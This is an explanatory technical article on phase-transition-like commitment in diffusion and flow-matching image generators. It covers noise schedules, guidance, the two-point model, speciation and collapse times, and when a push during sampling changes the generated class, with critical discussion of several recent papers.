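# Phase-transition-like behaviour in generative models and the timing of interventions

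## What does a phase transition mean in a generative model?

A generative model is a computer program that produces new images, sounds or texts resembling the examples in its training data. Diffusion models, a leading type of image generator, start from random noise and remove a little of it at each of many steps until a clean picture remains. Since 2023, physicists and machine-learning researchers have argued that the broad content of the picture, such as whether it will show a dog or a volcano, often settles within a short stretch of this process, while most of the remaining steps fill in detail. They describe this stretch using the language of phase transitions, the abrupt changes of state that physicists study in freezing water and cooling magnets. Machine-learning researchers also use the term "phase transition" for a jump in a network's abilities during training, which is a different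 phenomenon from what happens when a trained network generates a sample.

### Adding noise and removing it

Training begins with a clean example x_0, such as a photograph stored as a long list of numbers. The training program draws an equally long list of random numbers ε from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution and mixes the two:

x_t = α_t x_0 + σ_t ε

The time t measures how corrupted the example is. The weights α_t on the example and σ_t on the noise make up the noise schedule. In one common schedule, α_t² + σ_t² = 1, so the weight on the example falls as the weight on the noise rises. Another schedule keeps α_t at 1 and lets σ_t grow very large. The network takes x_t and t as input, outputs an estimate of x_0, and is trained to reduce the squared error of that estimate.

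Many different clean images could have produced the same noisy x_t. The best answer under squared error is therefore the average of all those images, each weighted by its probability given x_t (Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues, 2026, *Guidance as Variance Matching*). This average is called the denoised estimate, D(x_t). It is close to a blurry average of the whole training collection at very high noise, and close to a single image at very low noise. In between, if x_t could still become a dog or a volcano, the estimate is a blend of both.

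The denoised estimate also yields the score, the direction in which the probability density of noisy data rises fastest:

score(x_t) = (α_t D(x_t) − x_t) / σ_t²

*The statistical thermodynamics of generative diffusion models* (Ambrogioni, 2023) gives the intuition that, when α_t = 1, the score points from the current state towards the average of the clean candidates. Many networks instead estimate the noise ε, and simple algebra then gives D or the score.

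Sampling runs the other way. The program draws pure noise, computes the denoised estimate, moves part of the way towards it, and repeats. With α_t = 1, one step of the widely used DDIM sampler from noise level σ down to a lower level σ′ is

x′ = (σ′/σ) x + (1 − σ′/σ) D(x)

A step that halves the noise thus covers half the distance to the estimate. Fewer clean images are plausible at the new point, so the estimate shifts and the next step heads toward a slightly different point. The sequence of states from noise to picture is called the reverse trajectory. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes its progress as coarse-to-fine refinement.

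Flow matching, which several newer image generators use, is nearly equivalent to diffusion. Training uses a straight line between an example x_0 and noise ε, x_t = (1 − t)x_0 + tε, and the network learns the velocity along it, ε − x_0. The sampler then follows the learned velocity backwards from t = 1 to t = 0. Dividing x_t by 1 − t turns this into a diffusion process with noise level σ = t/(1 − t), so t = 0.5 corresponds to σ = 1 and t = 0.9 to σ = 9. A window that is narrow in t may therefore be wide in σ, and vice versa. Generation always starts at high noise, but papers count time in different directions. *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models* (Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2024) counts from the start of the noising process, so its large times come early in generation. *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models* (Raya and Ambrogioni, 2023) counts forwards from the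 start of generation.

### Where the randomness enters

Stochastic samplers add a little fresh noise at every step while removing more than they add, and they are described by a stochastic differential equation. Deterministic samplers such as DDIM add no noise and follow an ordinary differential equation, so the starting noise fixes the entire path. Generation is then a map from noise to pictures, as *Statistical Inference via Generative Models* (2026) puts it. *BayesFP*, a 2026 paper on flow-based policies, restates the standard result that adding noise to the deterministic equation, along with a compensating term proportional to the score, changes individual trajectories but keeps the distribution of states the same at every noise level. A continuum of samplers lies between the two kinds, differing in how much noise they inject.

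The difference matters for deciding when a sample's content settles. Suppose we stop a stochastic sampler halfway, copy the state a hundred times, and finish each copy with its own fresh noise. If fifty copies become dogs and fifty become volcanoes, the state has not committed to either. If ninety-nine become dogs, it has, for most purposes. Biroli and colleagues use pairs of such clones this way. Commitment is a matter of degree, so saying when it happens requires a threshold. If the learned score is exact, the proportion of dogs among the copies estimates the probability that the noisy state came from a dog picture rather than a volcano picture.

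With a deterministic sampler, the same test gives a hundred identical pictures whether one makes the copies at the first step or the last, because the starting noise determines the outcome. Even so, early in the run a classifier cannot identify the class from the denoised estimate, and a tiny displacement may be enough to change the outcome from a dog to a volcano. Later, the classifier can identify the class, and only a large displacement would change it. If a stochastic sampler finishes the run from an intermediate state, the clones may split evenly between dogs and volcanoes, even though the deterministic sampler would have produced only one of them. "The class is undecided at this step" may therefore mean that fresh noise could still change the class, that nobody can yet identify it from the denoised estimate, or that a small displacement would change it. These conditions usually occur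 together, but not always.

### Guidance

Guidance is an extra push, during sampling, towards a class or a text prompt. Its older form rests on Bayes' rule, which splits the score for images of class c into two parts:

∇ log p(x_t | c) = ∇ log p(x_t) + ∇ log p(c | x_t)

The first term on the right is the ordinary score. The second is the direction in which a classifier's probability for c rises fastest. Classifier guidance multiplies this second term by a scale w. At w = 1 the sampler uses the correct score for the class. Raising w above 1 overemphasises the class and typically makes the results less varied. The method needs a classifier that works on noisy images, and Lai and colleagues note that such classifiers have most difficulty with heavily corrupted inputs. This makes it harder to intervene early, when the images are noisiest.

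Classifier-free guidance, now the more usual form, does without the classifier. During training the program deletes the label or prompt from a random share of the examples, typically a tenth, so that one network learns both a conditional score s(x_t, c) and an unconditional score s(x_t). The sampler then exaggerates the difference:

s_w(x_t, c) = s(x_t) + w [s(x_t, c) − s(x_t)]

The same formula applies to denoised estimates. Users of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open text-to-image model, commonly set w = 7.5, far above the value of 1 that the probability theory suggests.

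Lai and colleagues show that guidance with a large w does not, in general, sample from the sharpened distribution proportional to p(x)p(c | x)^w. This is true even with perfect scores and perfect numerical integration, because the guided equation does not carry the sharpened density at one noise level to the sharpened density at the next. Backour and colleagues found that in the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the published scale made the denoised estimate less accurate than the plain conditional one at every step, by up to a factor of four. Their explanation is that averaging over candidates removes variance and guidance restores it. A rule based on this idea gives a scale of 7.44 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. If they are right, guidance restores variance as well as pulling a picture towards a class, and an experiment that uses guidance to find out when the class is still undecided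 measures both effects at once.

### A cooling magnet

The vocabulary of phase transitions comes from physics, and a piece of iron illustrates it well. We can treat each atom as a small magnet that points only up or down. The atoms tend to align with one another, and heat disturbs the alignment. Their average direction, m, ranges from −1 (all down) to +1 (all up). Above a critical temperature T_c, the ups and downs cancel and m is zero. Below T_c, the tendency to align outweighs the effect of heat, and m becomes positive or negative. A quantity like m, which is zero on one side of a transition and non-zero on the other, is called an order parameter.

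The laws governing the atoms are the same for up and down. The hot magnet shares that symmetry and the cold one does not, so physicists call the change symmetry breaking. It is spontaneous when a chance fluctuation, rather than an outside influence, determines which way the magnet points. Raya and Ambrogioni point out that the symmetry can still be seen across a whole collection of magnets, which point in all the directions open to them.

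In the simplest theory, due to Curie and Weiss, each atom responds to the average of all the others and to any outside field h:

m = tanh[(T_c m + h) / T]

With no field and T above T_c, the only solution is m = 0. Below T_c, two further solutions appear, equal and opposite, and m = 0 becomes unstable, like a ball balanced on a ridge. The point where the solutions branch is the critical point. For a weak field above T_c, the equation reduces to m ≈ h/(T − T_c), so a field at 1 per cent above T_c has a hundred times the effect of the same field at twice T_c. Physicists call this responsiveness susceptibility, and in the theory it becomes infinite at T_c.

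In a generative model, the noise level corresponds to temperature. For data in two classes, the order parameter can be the state's position along the line between the two class averages. While the noise is high, trajectories stay near the midpoint. Once the noise falls below a critical level, the midpoint becomes unstable and each trajectory moves toward one class. If the classes are dogs and volcanoes, each image shows one or the other, and only the collection of images contains both. For a data set of two points, Raya and Ambrogioni derived an equation very close to the Curie–Weiss equation.

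Papers differ on what corresponds to the external field in a generative model. Ambrogioni treats the noisy state as the field, with the denoised estimate responding to it as a magnet would. *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead treats guidance as the field, since it tilts the landscape towards the requested class. On their reading, guidance biases the sampler from outside, so the choice of class is no longer spontaneous.

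### How loosely the term applies

A generator's state moves by small amounts, and so does its denoised estimate if the steps are fine enough, but the probability of one final class rather than another changes quickly. Continuity alone doesn't rule out the comparison with a magnet, because the magnet's m also grows continuously from zero. But the magnet's curve has a true kink at T_c, and such a kink requires infinitely many atoms.

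Biroli and colleagues worked out what happens in a finite number of dimensions. Their data form two Gaussian clusters in d dimensions, and the distance between the clusters grows as the square root of d. Going backwards from noise, the probability that two clones end in the same cluster rises smoothly from one half to one. The rise is centred near a time of ½ log d, which they call the speciation time, and its width in the same units hardly depends on d. The centre is near 2.3 with a hundred dimensions and near 6.9 with a million, so ten thousand times as many dimensions make the crossover only three times as sharp relative to the total time. More pixels sharpen it only if they carry more information about the class. At the point they take as the threshold, over a fifth of the clone pairs still end in different clusters. In an image generator of realistic size, commitment to a class should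 therefore grow over a range of steps rather than happen at a single one.

Another difficulty is that a sampler may not reach equilibrium. A magnet cooled slowly enough settles at each temperature, whereas a sampler lowers the noise on a fixed schedule whether or not the state has settled. *How Out-of-Equilibrium Phase Transitions can Seed Pattern Formation in Trained Diffusion Models* (Ambrogioni, 2026) therefore describes the observed events as out-of-equilibrium instabilities in finite systems, which produce crossovers without the infinities of an equilibrium transition. Ambrogioni's 2023 paper had applied equilibrium statistical mechanics to a different object, the distribution of clean images compatible with one fixed noisy state. That distribution has the required mathematical form at every moment.

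The symmetry is also mostly absent. Dogs and volcanoes, for example, are not mirror images of each other, nor are they equally common or equally varied. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this makes "symmetry breaking" imprecise, but they keep it because it is the term used in the literature. The analogy is still useful because in both cases a middle state loses its stability and small influences then select one of several outcomes.

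### Sensitivity and control

The magnet analogy can also mislead. Near T_c, a weak upward field produces a strong upward magnetisation, so the magnet is both highly responsive and easy to steer, but only because it has a single axis. A noisy image has thousands of components, so the difference between sensitivity and control matters. Sensitivity is how much the final picture changes, in any direction, after a small disturbance. Control is how often an intervention produces the intended outcome, taking side effects into account.

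Ambrogioni's 2023 paper generalises susceptibility to a matrix whose entries measure how strongly each component of the denoised estimate responds to a small change in each component of the state. The matrix is proportional to the covariance of the clean images still compatible with the state, divided by the noise variance. At very high noise, the noise variance far exceeds the covariance, and at very low noise, only near-identical images remain compatible. For data in distinct classes, the response between classes therefore peaks at intermediate noise levels. The paper gives the example of a chance patch of green at the bottom of the picture that spreads and becomes a forest. This shows sensitivity, but it would be control only if someone had wanted a forest and known that green there would produce one.

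A small random push can often change the class of a model's output without making any particular class more likely. Suppose there are ten equally likely classes, and a push at a certain moment changes the class in 80 per cent of runs. If the new class is random among the other nine, any given class still comes up in 10 per cent of runs (2 per cent that were heading there and stayed, and 8 per cent that the push moved there), the same as with no push. Conversely, a prompt that has a small effect at every step may produce the requested animal nearly every time, even though no single step was especially sensitive.

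Instability also amplifies other perturbations, including noise. In Raya and Ambrogioni's two-point model, noise around the critical time almost entirely determines the outcome, because the dynamics damp earlier and later fluctuations. A deliberate push at that time has more effect, but in a stochastic sampler so does the fresh noise competing with it. To demonstrate control, researchers have to choose a target in advance, compare how often they hit it when they apply the same total amount of intervention (the dose) at different times, and check what else in the image has changed.

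## Why does a smooth process make a sudden choice?

The smallest data set that requires a choice has two equally likely examples, +μ and −μ, where μ is a list of numbers. We can think of them as a picture of a dog and a picture of a volcano, with their average at zero. Every quantity relevant to the choice has an exact formula, however long μ is. The formulas show how a smooth process can choose between the two examples in a short time.

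### The odds in the two-point model

A noisy state is x = ±αμ + σε. With Gaussian noise, the likelihood of each candidate falls with its squared distance from x, so the logarithm of the odds in favour of +μ is

(‖x + αμ‖² − ‖x − αμ‖²) / 2σ² = 2α⟨μ, x⟩ / σ²

where ⟨μ, x⟩ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The probability of +μ is therefore

q = sigmoid(2α⟨μ, x⟩ / σ²), with sigmoid(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

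Ambrogioni builds his statistical mechanics on the distribution over clean data, and this q is that distribution when the data has only two points. If the score is exact, q is also the probability that a stochastic sampler now at x will finish at +μ.

The noise schedule matters only through one number, s = α‖μ‖/σ, which is the distance of each example from the midpoint in units of the noise. Let z be the position of the state along the direction of μ, in the same units. The log-odds are then 2sz. Among runs that finish at +μ, z is normally distributed with mean s and standard deviation 1, so the log-odds have mean 2s² and standard deviation 2s. At s = 0.5 the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1, so the state is only weak evidence of where the run will finish. At s = 1 both are 2. At s = 2 the mean is 8, which corresponds to odds of about 3,000 to 1, and the standard deviation is only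 4.

In the schedule with α = e^(−t), s grows almost exponentially as t falls, and the average log-odds grow as s². The sigmoid is nearly flat for large inputs of either sign, so the probability changes much only while the log-odds are within a limited range. The outcome can therefore go from undecided to settled without any step being larger than the steps around it.

### The fork

The denoised estimate in this model is D(x) = μ tanh(sz). Putting it into the formula for the score gives the component along μ:

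(s tanh(sz) − z) / σ

The −z term pulls the state back to the midpoint. The other term pushes it further toward whichever side it is already on, and this feedback strengthens as s grows. The two terms balance where z = s tanh(sz). Setting m = z/s gives m = tanh(s²m), which is the zero-field Curie–Weiss equation with s² in place of T_c/T.

For s below 1, the only solution is z = 0. As s rises above 1, the midpoint changes from a peak of the noisy density to a dip, and two new peaks move away from it at z ≈ ±√(3(s² − 1)). Because of the square root, they separate quickly, and by s = 1.1 each is about 0.7 noise units from the midpoint. On a diagram of the balance points against time, one line splits into three, two stable and one unstable, which mathematicians call a pitchfork bifurcation. At the split, nothing holds the state in place along μ, and physicists call such a direction a soft mode.

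Raya and Ambrogioni derived the pitchfork for the points −1 and +1 using the sampler's drift, or average motion, rather than the score alone. In their schedule the noising process shrinks the data, so the sampler has to expand them again, and this outward motion helps to destabilise the midpoint. The curvature of their potential at the midpoint is zero when α⁴ + 2α² = 1, so α = √(√2 − 1) ≈ 0.6436, or s ≈ 0.84. For two distant clusters in many dimensions, the corresponding potential of Biroli and colleagues loses its single minimum at s ≈ 0.71. The peaks of the noisy density itself split at s = 1. All three thresholds are correct, but they describe different landscapes for the same process, so none of them can identify the particular sampler step at which the choice happens.

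Raya and Ambrogioni start sampling late because, they claim, noise around the critical time determines almost all of the outcome. We can check this claim with the formula for q. The state at s = 0.5 already accounts for 20 per cent of the variance in the final outcome, the state at s = 1 for 55 per cent, and the state at s = 2 for 93 per cent. "Around the critical time" therefore has to mean a fourfold range of s, from 0.5 to 2, to cover even 73 per cent of the variance.

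### The speciation time and the collapse

For larger data sets Biroli and colleagues replace ‖μ‖² with Λ, the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix. This is the variance of the data along the direction in which they vary most, and for the two points it equals ‖μ‖² exactly. Noising for a time t shrinks that variance to Λe^(−2t), while the variance of the noise approaches 1. The noise hides the main direction when the two are equal:

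Λe^(−2t_S) = 1, so t_S = ½ log Λ

This is the speciation time, and for large Λ it corresponds to s = 1. With Λ = 1,000, the speciation time is about 3.45. As s rises from 0.5 to 2, t falls from 4.15 to 2.76, and the width of this interval stays close to log 4 ≈ 1.39 for any larger Λ. Biroli and colleagues state that setting the ratio to 1 is a convention and that another number of order one would work as well.

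Other papers derive the same threshold in different ways. In *Nonequilbrium physics of generative diffusion models*, Yu and Huang (2024) treat the reverse process as inference about a hidden clean example and prove that the sampler's potential energy equals the free energy of that inference problem. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) finds the same leading logarithm of Λ for discrete data.

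How sudden the transition looks also depends on the noise schedule. *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* (2026) compares the schedule that shrinks the data with the one that keeps α at 1. Relative to the speciation time, the crossover narrows as the dimension d grows only in the first schedule. In the second, its width on the original axis grows as √d. The two-point model explains the difference. With α = 1, s rises from 0.5 to 2 as the noise level falls from 2‖μ‖ to ½‖μ‖, a factor of four however far apart the points are.

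Λ is modest for real images. Biroli and colleagues trained models on pairs of classes and found values from 3.05, for pandas and seashores at 16 by 16 pixels, to 60.5, for larger pictures from the LSUN collection. The corresponding speciation times range from 0.56 to 2.05. At Λ = 3.05, the approximation that the noise variance is 1 is poor, and t_S corresponds to s ≈ 1.2. The measured fractions of agreeing clones nonetheless followed similar curves on all five data sets when time was divided by t_S.

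In their figures, Λ also depends on resolution. The panda and seashore pictures at 32 by 32 pixels contain four times as many values as the smaller versions, and Λ is almost exactly four times as large, at 12.1. Independent noise on neighbouring pixels averages out, so hiding the same content in a larger picture takes more noise. A window measured at one resolution therefore needs correction before it is used at another.

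A second transition comes later in generation. If the network has learned the exact score of its finite training set, each trajectory must finish at one of the training examples. Biroli and colleagues call the moment when a single example captures the trajectory the collapse time, t_C. Their argument compares volumes. Each of the n training examples, once noised, occupies a ball in the space of pictures, and the balls grow with the noise. While they are separate, the noisy state identifies its example. Once they fill the region that the true distribution occupies, it no longer does. For Gaussian clusters of variance v in d dimensions,

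t_C = ½ log[1 + v / (n^(2/d) − 1)]

With v = 1, d = 3,072 and a million examples, the collapse occurs at t ≈ 2.4, and speciation occurs at about t = 4.0 if Λ = d. Delaying the collapse to t = 0.1 would take about 10^1139 examples. Real networks avoid it because they learn a smoother score than the exact one. Biroli and colleagues had to cut the training sets to 200 images for LSUN and 2,000 for ImageNet to see it. In the two-point data set, the two transitions coincide because choosing a class means choosing a training example.

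### What a push achieves

The two-point model also tells us when an intervention works best. Suppose we move the state by c noise units towards +μ, once, and let the stochastic sampler finish. The log-odds rise by 2sc, and the slope of the sigmoid is q(1 − q), so for small c the average probability of finishing at +μ rises by

c · 2s · E[q(1 − q)]

where E is the average over all runs at that noise level. The factor 2s measures how much the push counts as evidence, and it is small early on. The average of q(1 − q) measures how undecided the runs still are, and it is small later.

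The values in the table were calculated for this reference by numerical integration. The second column gives the share of clone pairs that end at the same point. The other columns give the rise in probability per unit of push, for pushes small enough that doubling the push doubles the effect.

| s | Clone pairs that agree | Stochastic sampler, push in noise units | Stochastic sampler, α = 1, push in units of ‖μ‖ | Deterministic sampler, push in noise units |
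|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 53% | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 71% | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 78% | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 1.25 | 85% | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 1.5 | 90% | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 97% | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

The 78 per cent agreement at s = 1 matches the value of 0.775 that Biroli and colleagues found at their speciation time. Under the stochastic sampler, a push measured in noise units has the most effect at s ≈ 0.82, but the peak is broad, and a push at s = 0.5 still has 85 per cent of the maximum effect. A push of 0.1 noise units at s = 0.8 raises the probability only from 50 to 52.3 per cent. A much larger push, of two noise units at s = 1, raises it to about 88 per cent.

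If the noise is added without shrinking the data and the push has a fixed absolute size, the best moment to push comes later in generation. A push of size δ amounts to δ/σ noise units, so the same push becomes larger relative to the noise as σ falls. The peak moves to s ≈ 1.23, which shifts the best moment from σ ≈ 1.22‖μ‖ to σ ≈ 0.81‖μ‖. Neither unit is right in general, and two experimenters who fix the push size in different units could both correctly report different best moments for the same model.

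Using the deterministic sampler changes the answer more. Its trajectories never cross the midpoint, so each run ends on the side where it already is, and a push changes the outcome only for runs within c of the midpoint on the wrong side. Their share is about 0.40 · e^(−s²/2) · c, which is greatest at the start, so there is no intermediate peak with that sampler and that unit. Under the stochastic sampler, an early push has less effect because the noise added later outweighs it.

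All these figures are for a push along μ. In a picture of 3,072 numbers, a push in a random direction typically has only 1/55 of its length along μ, and it is equally likely to move the picture towards either point.

### Unequal classes and curved spaces

The pitchfork requires the two points to be mirror images with equal weight. If +μ is three times as common as −μ, the condition for a peak becomes z = s tanh(sz + ½ log 3), and the single early peak drifts smoothly towards the common example instead of splitting. A second peak, for the rare example, appears separately at s ≈ 1.42, together with a dip between the two peaks. This sudden appearance of a peak and a dip is called a fold, or saddle-node bifurcation. The choice still depends on the odds, with log 3 added to the log-odds in the formula for q.

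*A Theory of Speciation in Generative Diffusion Models on Compact Riemannian Manifolds* (Marta and Causin, 2026) proves that, for a broad family of mixtures, the fold is typical and the pitchfork requires exact symmetry. Its simplest example is an equation in which a parameter a measures the departure from symmetry. When a = 0, new balance points appear at the moment the old one loses stability. When a is not zero, they appear some distance from the old one, which loses stability only after a delay of a².

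Because of this delay, "speciation time" can mean more than one thing. *Generative diffusion in long-range correlated landscapes* (2026) distinguishes the time when a trajectory becomes committed to a class from the time when the landscape changes shape. The second can be defined as either the time when the original basin stops being convex or the time when other basins first exist. These two times coincide for symmetric data, but in general the old basin can remain intact for a while after others have formed, just as water can remain liquid below its freezing point.

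*Score Shocks* (2026) gives an exact test for the change of shape in a mixture of many clusters. The test weights each cluster by its posterior probability at a reference point, computes the covariance C of the cluster means under those weights, and finds the noise level where the largest eigenvalue of C/σ² equals 1. For two equal points and α = 1, this gives s = 1. The level can be found by bisection, and the computation per step grows with the square of the number of clusters. The test checks stability only at the chosen point, so it may miss a new basin that opens elsewhere.

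Marta and Causin mainly study data that lie on a curved surface, such as directions on a sphere. The shape of the surface affects both how fast noise spreads and the speciation time. For two equal clusters, the speciation time depends on the length of the shortest path between them along the surface. On a sphere, the peaks and dips of any smooth density in general position must together outnumber its saddles by two. The score must therefore have some balance points that correspond to no class of data and exist only because the surface closes on itself, so a method that counts every balance point as a class would get the number of classes wrong.

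### Classes without separate averages

Λ is a useful guide only if the classes differ in their averages. Two textures can have the same average picture and still be easy to tell apart. Achilli, Benedetti and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Speciation Transitions in Diffusion Models with General Class Structure*, start instead from the classifier that assigns a noisy state to its most probable class. For a state that came from class r, they take the log-likelihood under r minus the log-likelihood under a rival class s. Two classes merge, as noise increases, at the time when

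average of the difference = K × standard deviation of the difference

The constant K sets how strict the test is. In the two-point model, where s is now the separation in noise units, the average is 2s² and the standard deviation is 2s, so the criterion reduces to s = K. Setting K = 1 recovers t_S = ½ log Λ.

The same comparison shows how the time grows with the number of dimensions N. When the class averages differ in every dimension by an amount that does not shrink with N, the average evidence is proportional to N e^(−2t) and its standard deviation to √N e^(−t). The two are comparable at t ≈ ½ log N. When only the variances or correlations differ, noise weakens the evidence faster. The average is proportional to N e^(−4t) and the standard deviation to √N e^(−2t), which gives t ≈ ¼ log N. With a million dimensions, the first time is about 6.91 and the second about 3.45. Generation runs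 from large t to small, so a sampler fixes differences in the average long before differences only in texture, if both are spread over the whole picture.

Achilli and colleagues tested the criterion on chains of up-and-down magnets at different temperatures. Neighbouring magnets agree more often in colder chains, but each magnet averages zero at every temperature. The researchers noised samples to time t, ran the exact reverse process, and checked whether the result still belonged to its original class. In a mixture of two chains, K = 3 corresponded to about 1 per cent of samples changing class, and K = 1 to about 15 per cent.

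For three chains of 1,600 magnets, two at similar temperatures and one much colder, the criterion predicted merging times of 0.42 and 1.39, and the measured class changes followed that pattern. Generation reverses the order of merging, so a run first settles whether it will be the cold chain and, if not, later settles which of the two warm ones it will be. As N grows, the decision times grow as log N, but the gaps between them stay finite. The criterion for each pair of classes does not involve the other classes. Achilli and colleagues could compute the score of these chains exactly, so the test confirms the criterion but does not show how a trained network would behave.

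### Bounds for finite dimensions

The results of Achilli and colleagues, like those of Biroli and colleagues, become exact only as the dimension goes to infinity. *Critical windows* (Li and Chen, 2024) proves bounds that hold at any size but are less precise. It considers a population made of many groups, such as brown cats within cats within all animals. Suppose we add noise to an image of a brown cat for a time t, then run the stochastic reverse process. The result is still a brown cat if t is small and could be any animal if t is large. There may be a range of t in between where it is a random cat.

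The range runs from T_lower to T_upper. T_lower is the first time at which the distributions of noised brown cats and noised cats in general are within ε of each other. T_upper is the last time at which every kind of cat has almost no overlap with any other kind of animal. If t lies between them, the result follows the distribution of cats, up to an error proportional to ε. The proof first shows that above T_lower, brown cats and cats start the reverse process from nearly the same distribution, so they end with nearly the same one. It then shows that below T_upper, the score of the whole population at a noisy cat nearly equals the score for cats alone, so the sampler is very unlikely to leave the cats.

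T_lower depends on the logarithm of the largest distance between the averages of brown cats and other cats, and T_upper on the logarithm of the smallest distance between cats and everything else. The length of the range between them therefore depends on the logarithm of the ratio of these distances. This range lies between two decisions. During generation, "cat" settles at noise levels around and above T_upper, and "brown" settles below T_lower. For data arranged as a tree, Li and Chen chain these ranges into a sequence of choices from the coarsest branch to the finest.

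The bounds are rigorous but can be very loose. With ε = 0.1, groups of identical shape and unit width, and 3,072 dimensions, Li and Chen's general lemma guarantees an interval only if other animals are about 25,000 times as far from cats as brown cats are from other cats. For bell-shaped groups, the overlap has an exact formula, and with two equally common kinds of cat, a ratio of about 11 is enough to put T_lower below T_upper. The final error also includes a factor that grows with the number of groups and their distance from the origin, so a useful guarantee needs a much smaller ε and therefore a wider separation. Li and Chen assume a perfect score, continuous time, and groups that each have a single, sharply curved peak, although a class may consist of many such groups.

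### When the assumptions fail

The sudden choice depends mostly on the assumption that the classes are well separated. If the two points become clusters of variance v, the formula for q keeps its form, with σ² + α²v in place of σ², so the effective s can never exceed ‖μ‖/√v. When this limit is 3 or more, runs commit almost completely. When it is 1, runs do not commit, because even a finished, noise-free sample often cannot be assigned to a cluster with confidence.

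A large Λ does not guarantee that there are classes either. Consider pictures that differ mainly in brightness, which follows a single normal distribution of variance Λ. The formula gives the same speciation time, and the early course is almost the same. The noisy state accounts for 20 per cent of the variance in final brightness at s = 0.5 and 50 per cent at s = 1, compared with 20 and 55 per cent for the two points. By s = 3, however, the figure is 90 per cent for brightness and 99.6 per cent for the two points, because a choice between separate alternatives can be finished while a continuous quantity is still being refined. An experiment that measures only the first half of this rise could not distinguish a choice from gradual estimation.

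The drift can mislead in the same way. For a single bell curve of variance 3, the centre of the stochastic sampler's potential becomes unstable at α² = 0.5 only because the samples have to spread out. The reverse mistake is also possible, since samples may commit to one of several classes with equal means without affecting Λ. The survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) also stresses that speciation does not require different means.

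When the score is inexact, q no longer equals the probability of the final class. Marta and Causin show that, to first order, only the component of a small, smooth error along the critical direction shifts the time of a fold. A network with a low average error could therefore still misplace the transition if that error lies along the critical direction. Biroli and colleagues point out that a smoothed score may also yield realistic pictures in the wrong proportions, such as too many dogs and too few volcanoes. Smoothing also prevents the collapse onto training examples, so the same error that lets a model produce new pictures can bias its choice between classes.

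## Do the competing explanations describe the same event?

In the two-point model, the choice of class is a shift in the odds between two candidates. Three papers from 2026 explain sudden commitment in other terms. One uses the geometry of the data, another uses waves of light and dark across the picture, and the third uses the distance between a patch and the information needed to clean it. If these explanations all describe the same event, a measurement based on any of them should show when the class settles.

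### States with two nearest clean examples

*The Geometry of Phase Transitions in Generative Dynamics via Projection Caustics* (Sakamoto and Sakamoto, 2026) starts from the set of all possible clean examples, called the support of the data. Most noisy states have a single nearest point in the support, and those with more than one make up the projection caustic. For two data points, the caustic is the plane halfway between them. For data on two lines that cross at right angles, it is the pair of diagonals between the lines.

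At low noise and away from the caustic, the score points almost straight at the nearest clean point, and the density and curvature of the data add only small corrections. Near the caustic, two parts of the support, or branches, compete. Let S₁ and S₂ be the squared distances from the state to the nearest point on each branch. The weight of branch 1 in the score is then

w₁ = 1 / (1 + exp[(S₁ − S₂)/(2σ²) − log(B₁/B₂)])

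where B₁ and B₂ measure how much data lies around each nearest point. The score is approximately w₁ times the pull towards branch 1 plus (1 − w₁) times the pull towards branch 2.

If B₁ = B₂, the weight w₁ falls from 90 to 10 per cent as S₁ − S₂ rises by 8.8σ². When the two nearest points are a distance d apart, this happens within a layer about 4.4σ²/d thick, so halving the noise makes the layer a quarter as thick. If branch 1 has more data, the layer moves slightly towards branch 2, by an amount also proportional to σ².

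For the two-point model with α = 1, w₁ is the probability q from the last section, so the two accounts agree there. But a caustic is a place rather than a moment, and the halfway plane is in the same place at every noise level. The layer around it thins as σ², while the spread of the noisy states shrinks only as σ. Trajectories start inside this layer and commit by leaving it. By the formula for q, the share of states with log-odds between −1 and 1 falls from 95 per cent at s = 0.25 to 24 per cent at s = 1 and 3 per cent at s = 2.

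The agreement is harder to extend to real images, because Sakamoto and Sakamoto derive their formula in the limit of vanishing noise. An image's class is settled when the noise is comparable to the distance between classes, and many images may still share the weight at that point. With a finite training set and an exact score, the caustic consists of the boundaries between individual training examples, but the nearest example starts to dominate only at the collapse, after speciation.

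The score also turns only slightly at high noise. In a picture of D numbers, noise puts the state about σ√D from either candidate, so the directions to the two are nearly parallel. With D = 3,072, they differ by about 2 degrees at s = 1 and about 20 degrees at s = 10. A measure based on the score's direction therefore responds more strongly to choices made late in generation. Sakamoto and Sakamoto propose such a measure, the Critical Boundary Detector (CBD), and expect its peaks to be most informative at low noise.

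### Commitment near a cusp

To compare the caustic with actual commitments, Sakamoto and Sakamoto trained a small diffusion model on 30,000 points along the curve (u², u³), whose upper and lower branches meet at a cusp (a sharp tip). They ran 1,500 trajectories of 300 steps each, and 770 finished on the upper branch. They estimated each intermediate state's probability of finishing on the upper branch from where the trajectories of the 25 nearest states at the same step ended. They counted a trajectory as committed at the first step where this probability rose above 90 per cent or fell below 10 per cent.

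Sakamoto and Sakamoto then marked the band where the squared distances to the two nearest branches differ by at most a fixed multiple of σ², using the noise level at step 165 throughout. Almost all trajectories (98.3 per cent) entered this band at some point, but 52.9 per cent committed outside it. For those, the median gap between commitment and the nearest step spent in the band was one step, and the mean was 15.75. They conclude that commitment occurs preferentially near the band.

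Their figures do not support that conclusion. The band contains 56.0 per cent of all trajectory points, so nearly every trajectory would enter it even if the band were unrelated to commitment. If each trajectory had committed at a random step, about 56 per cent of commitments would have fallen inside the band. The observed share was 47.1 per cent, roughly seven standard errors lower. The median distance from the band was 0.322 for commitment points but essentially zero for all trajectory points, because more than half of those are inside it. The one-step gap has no such baseline, and trajectories spend so much time in the band that a random step outside it might also come shortly before or after a period inside.

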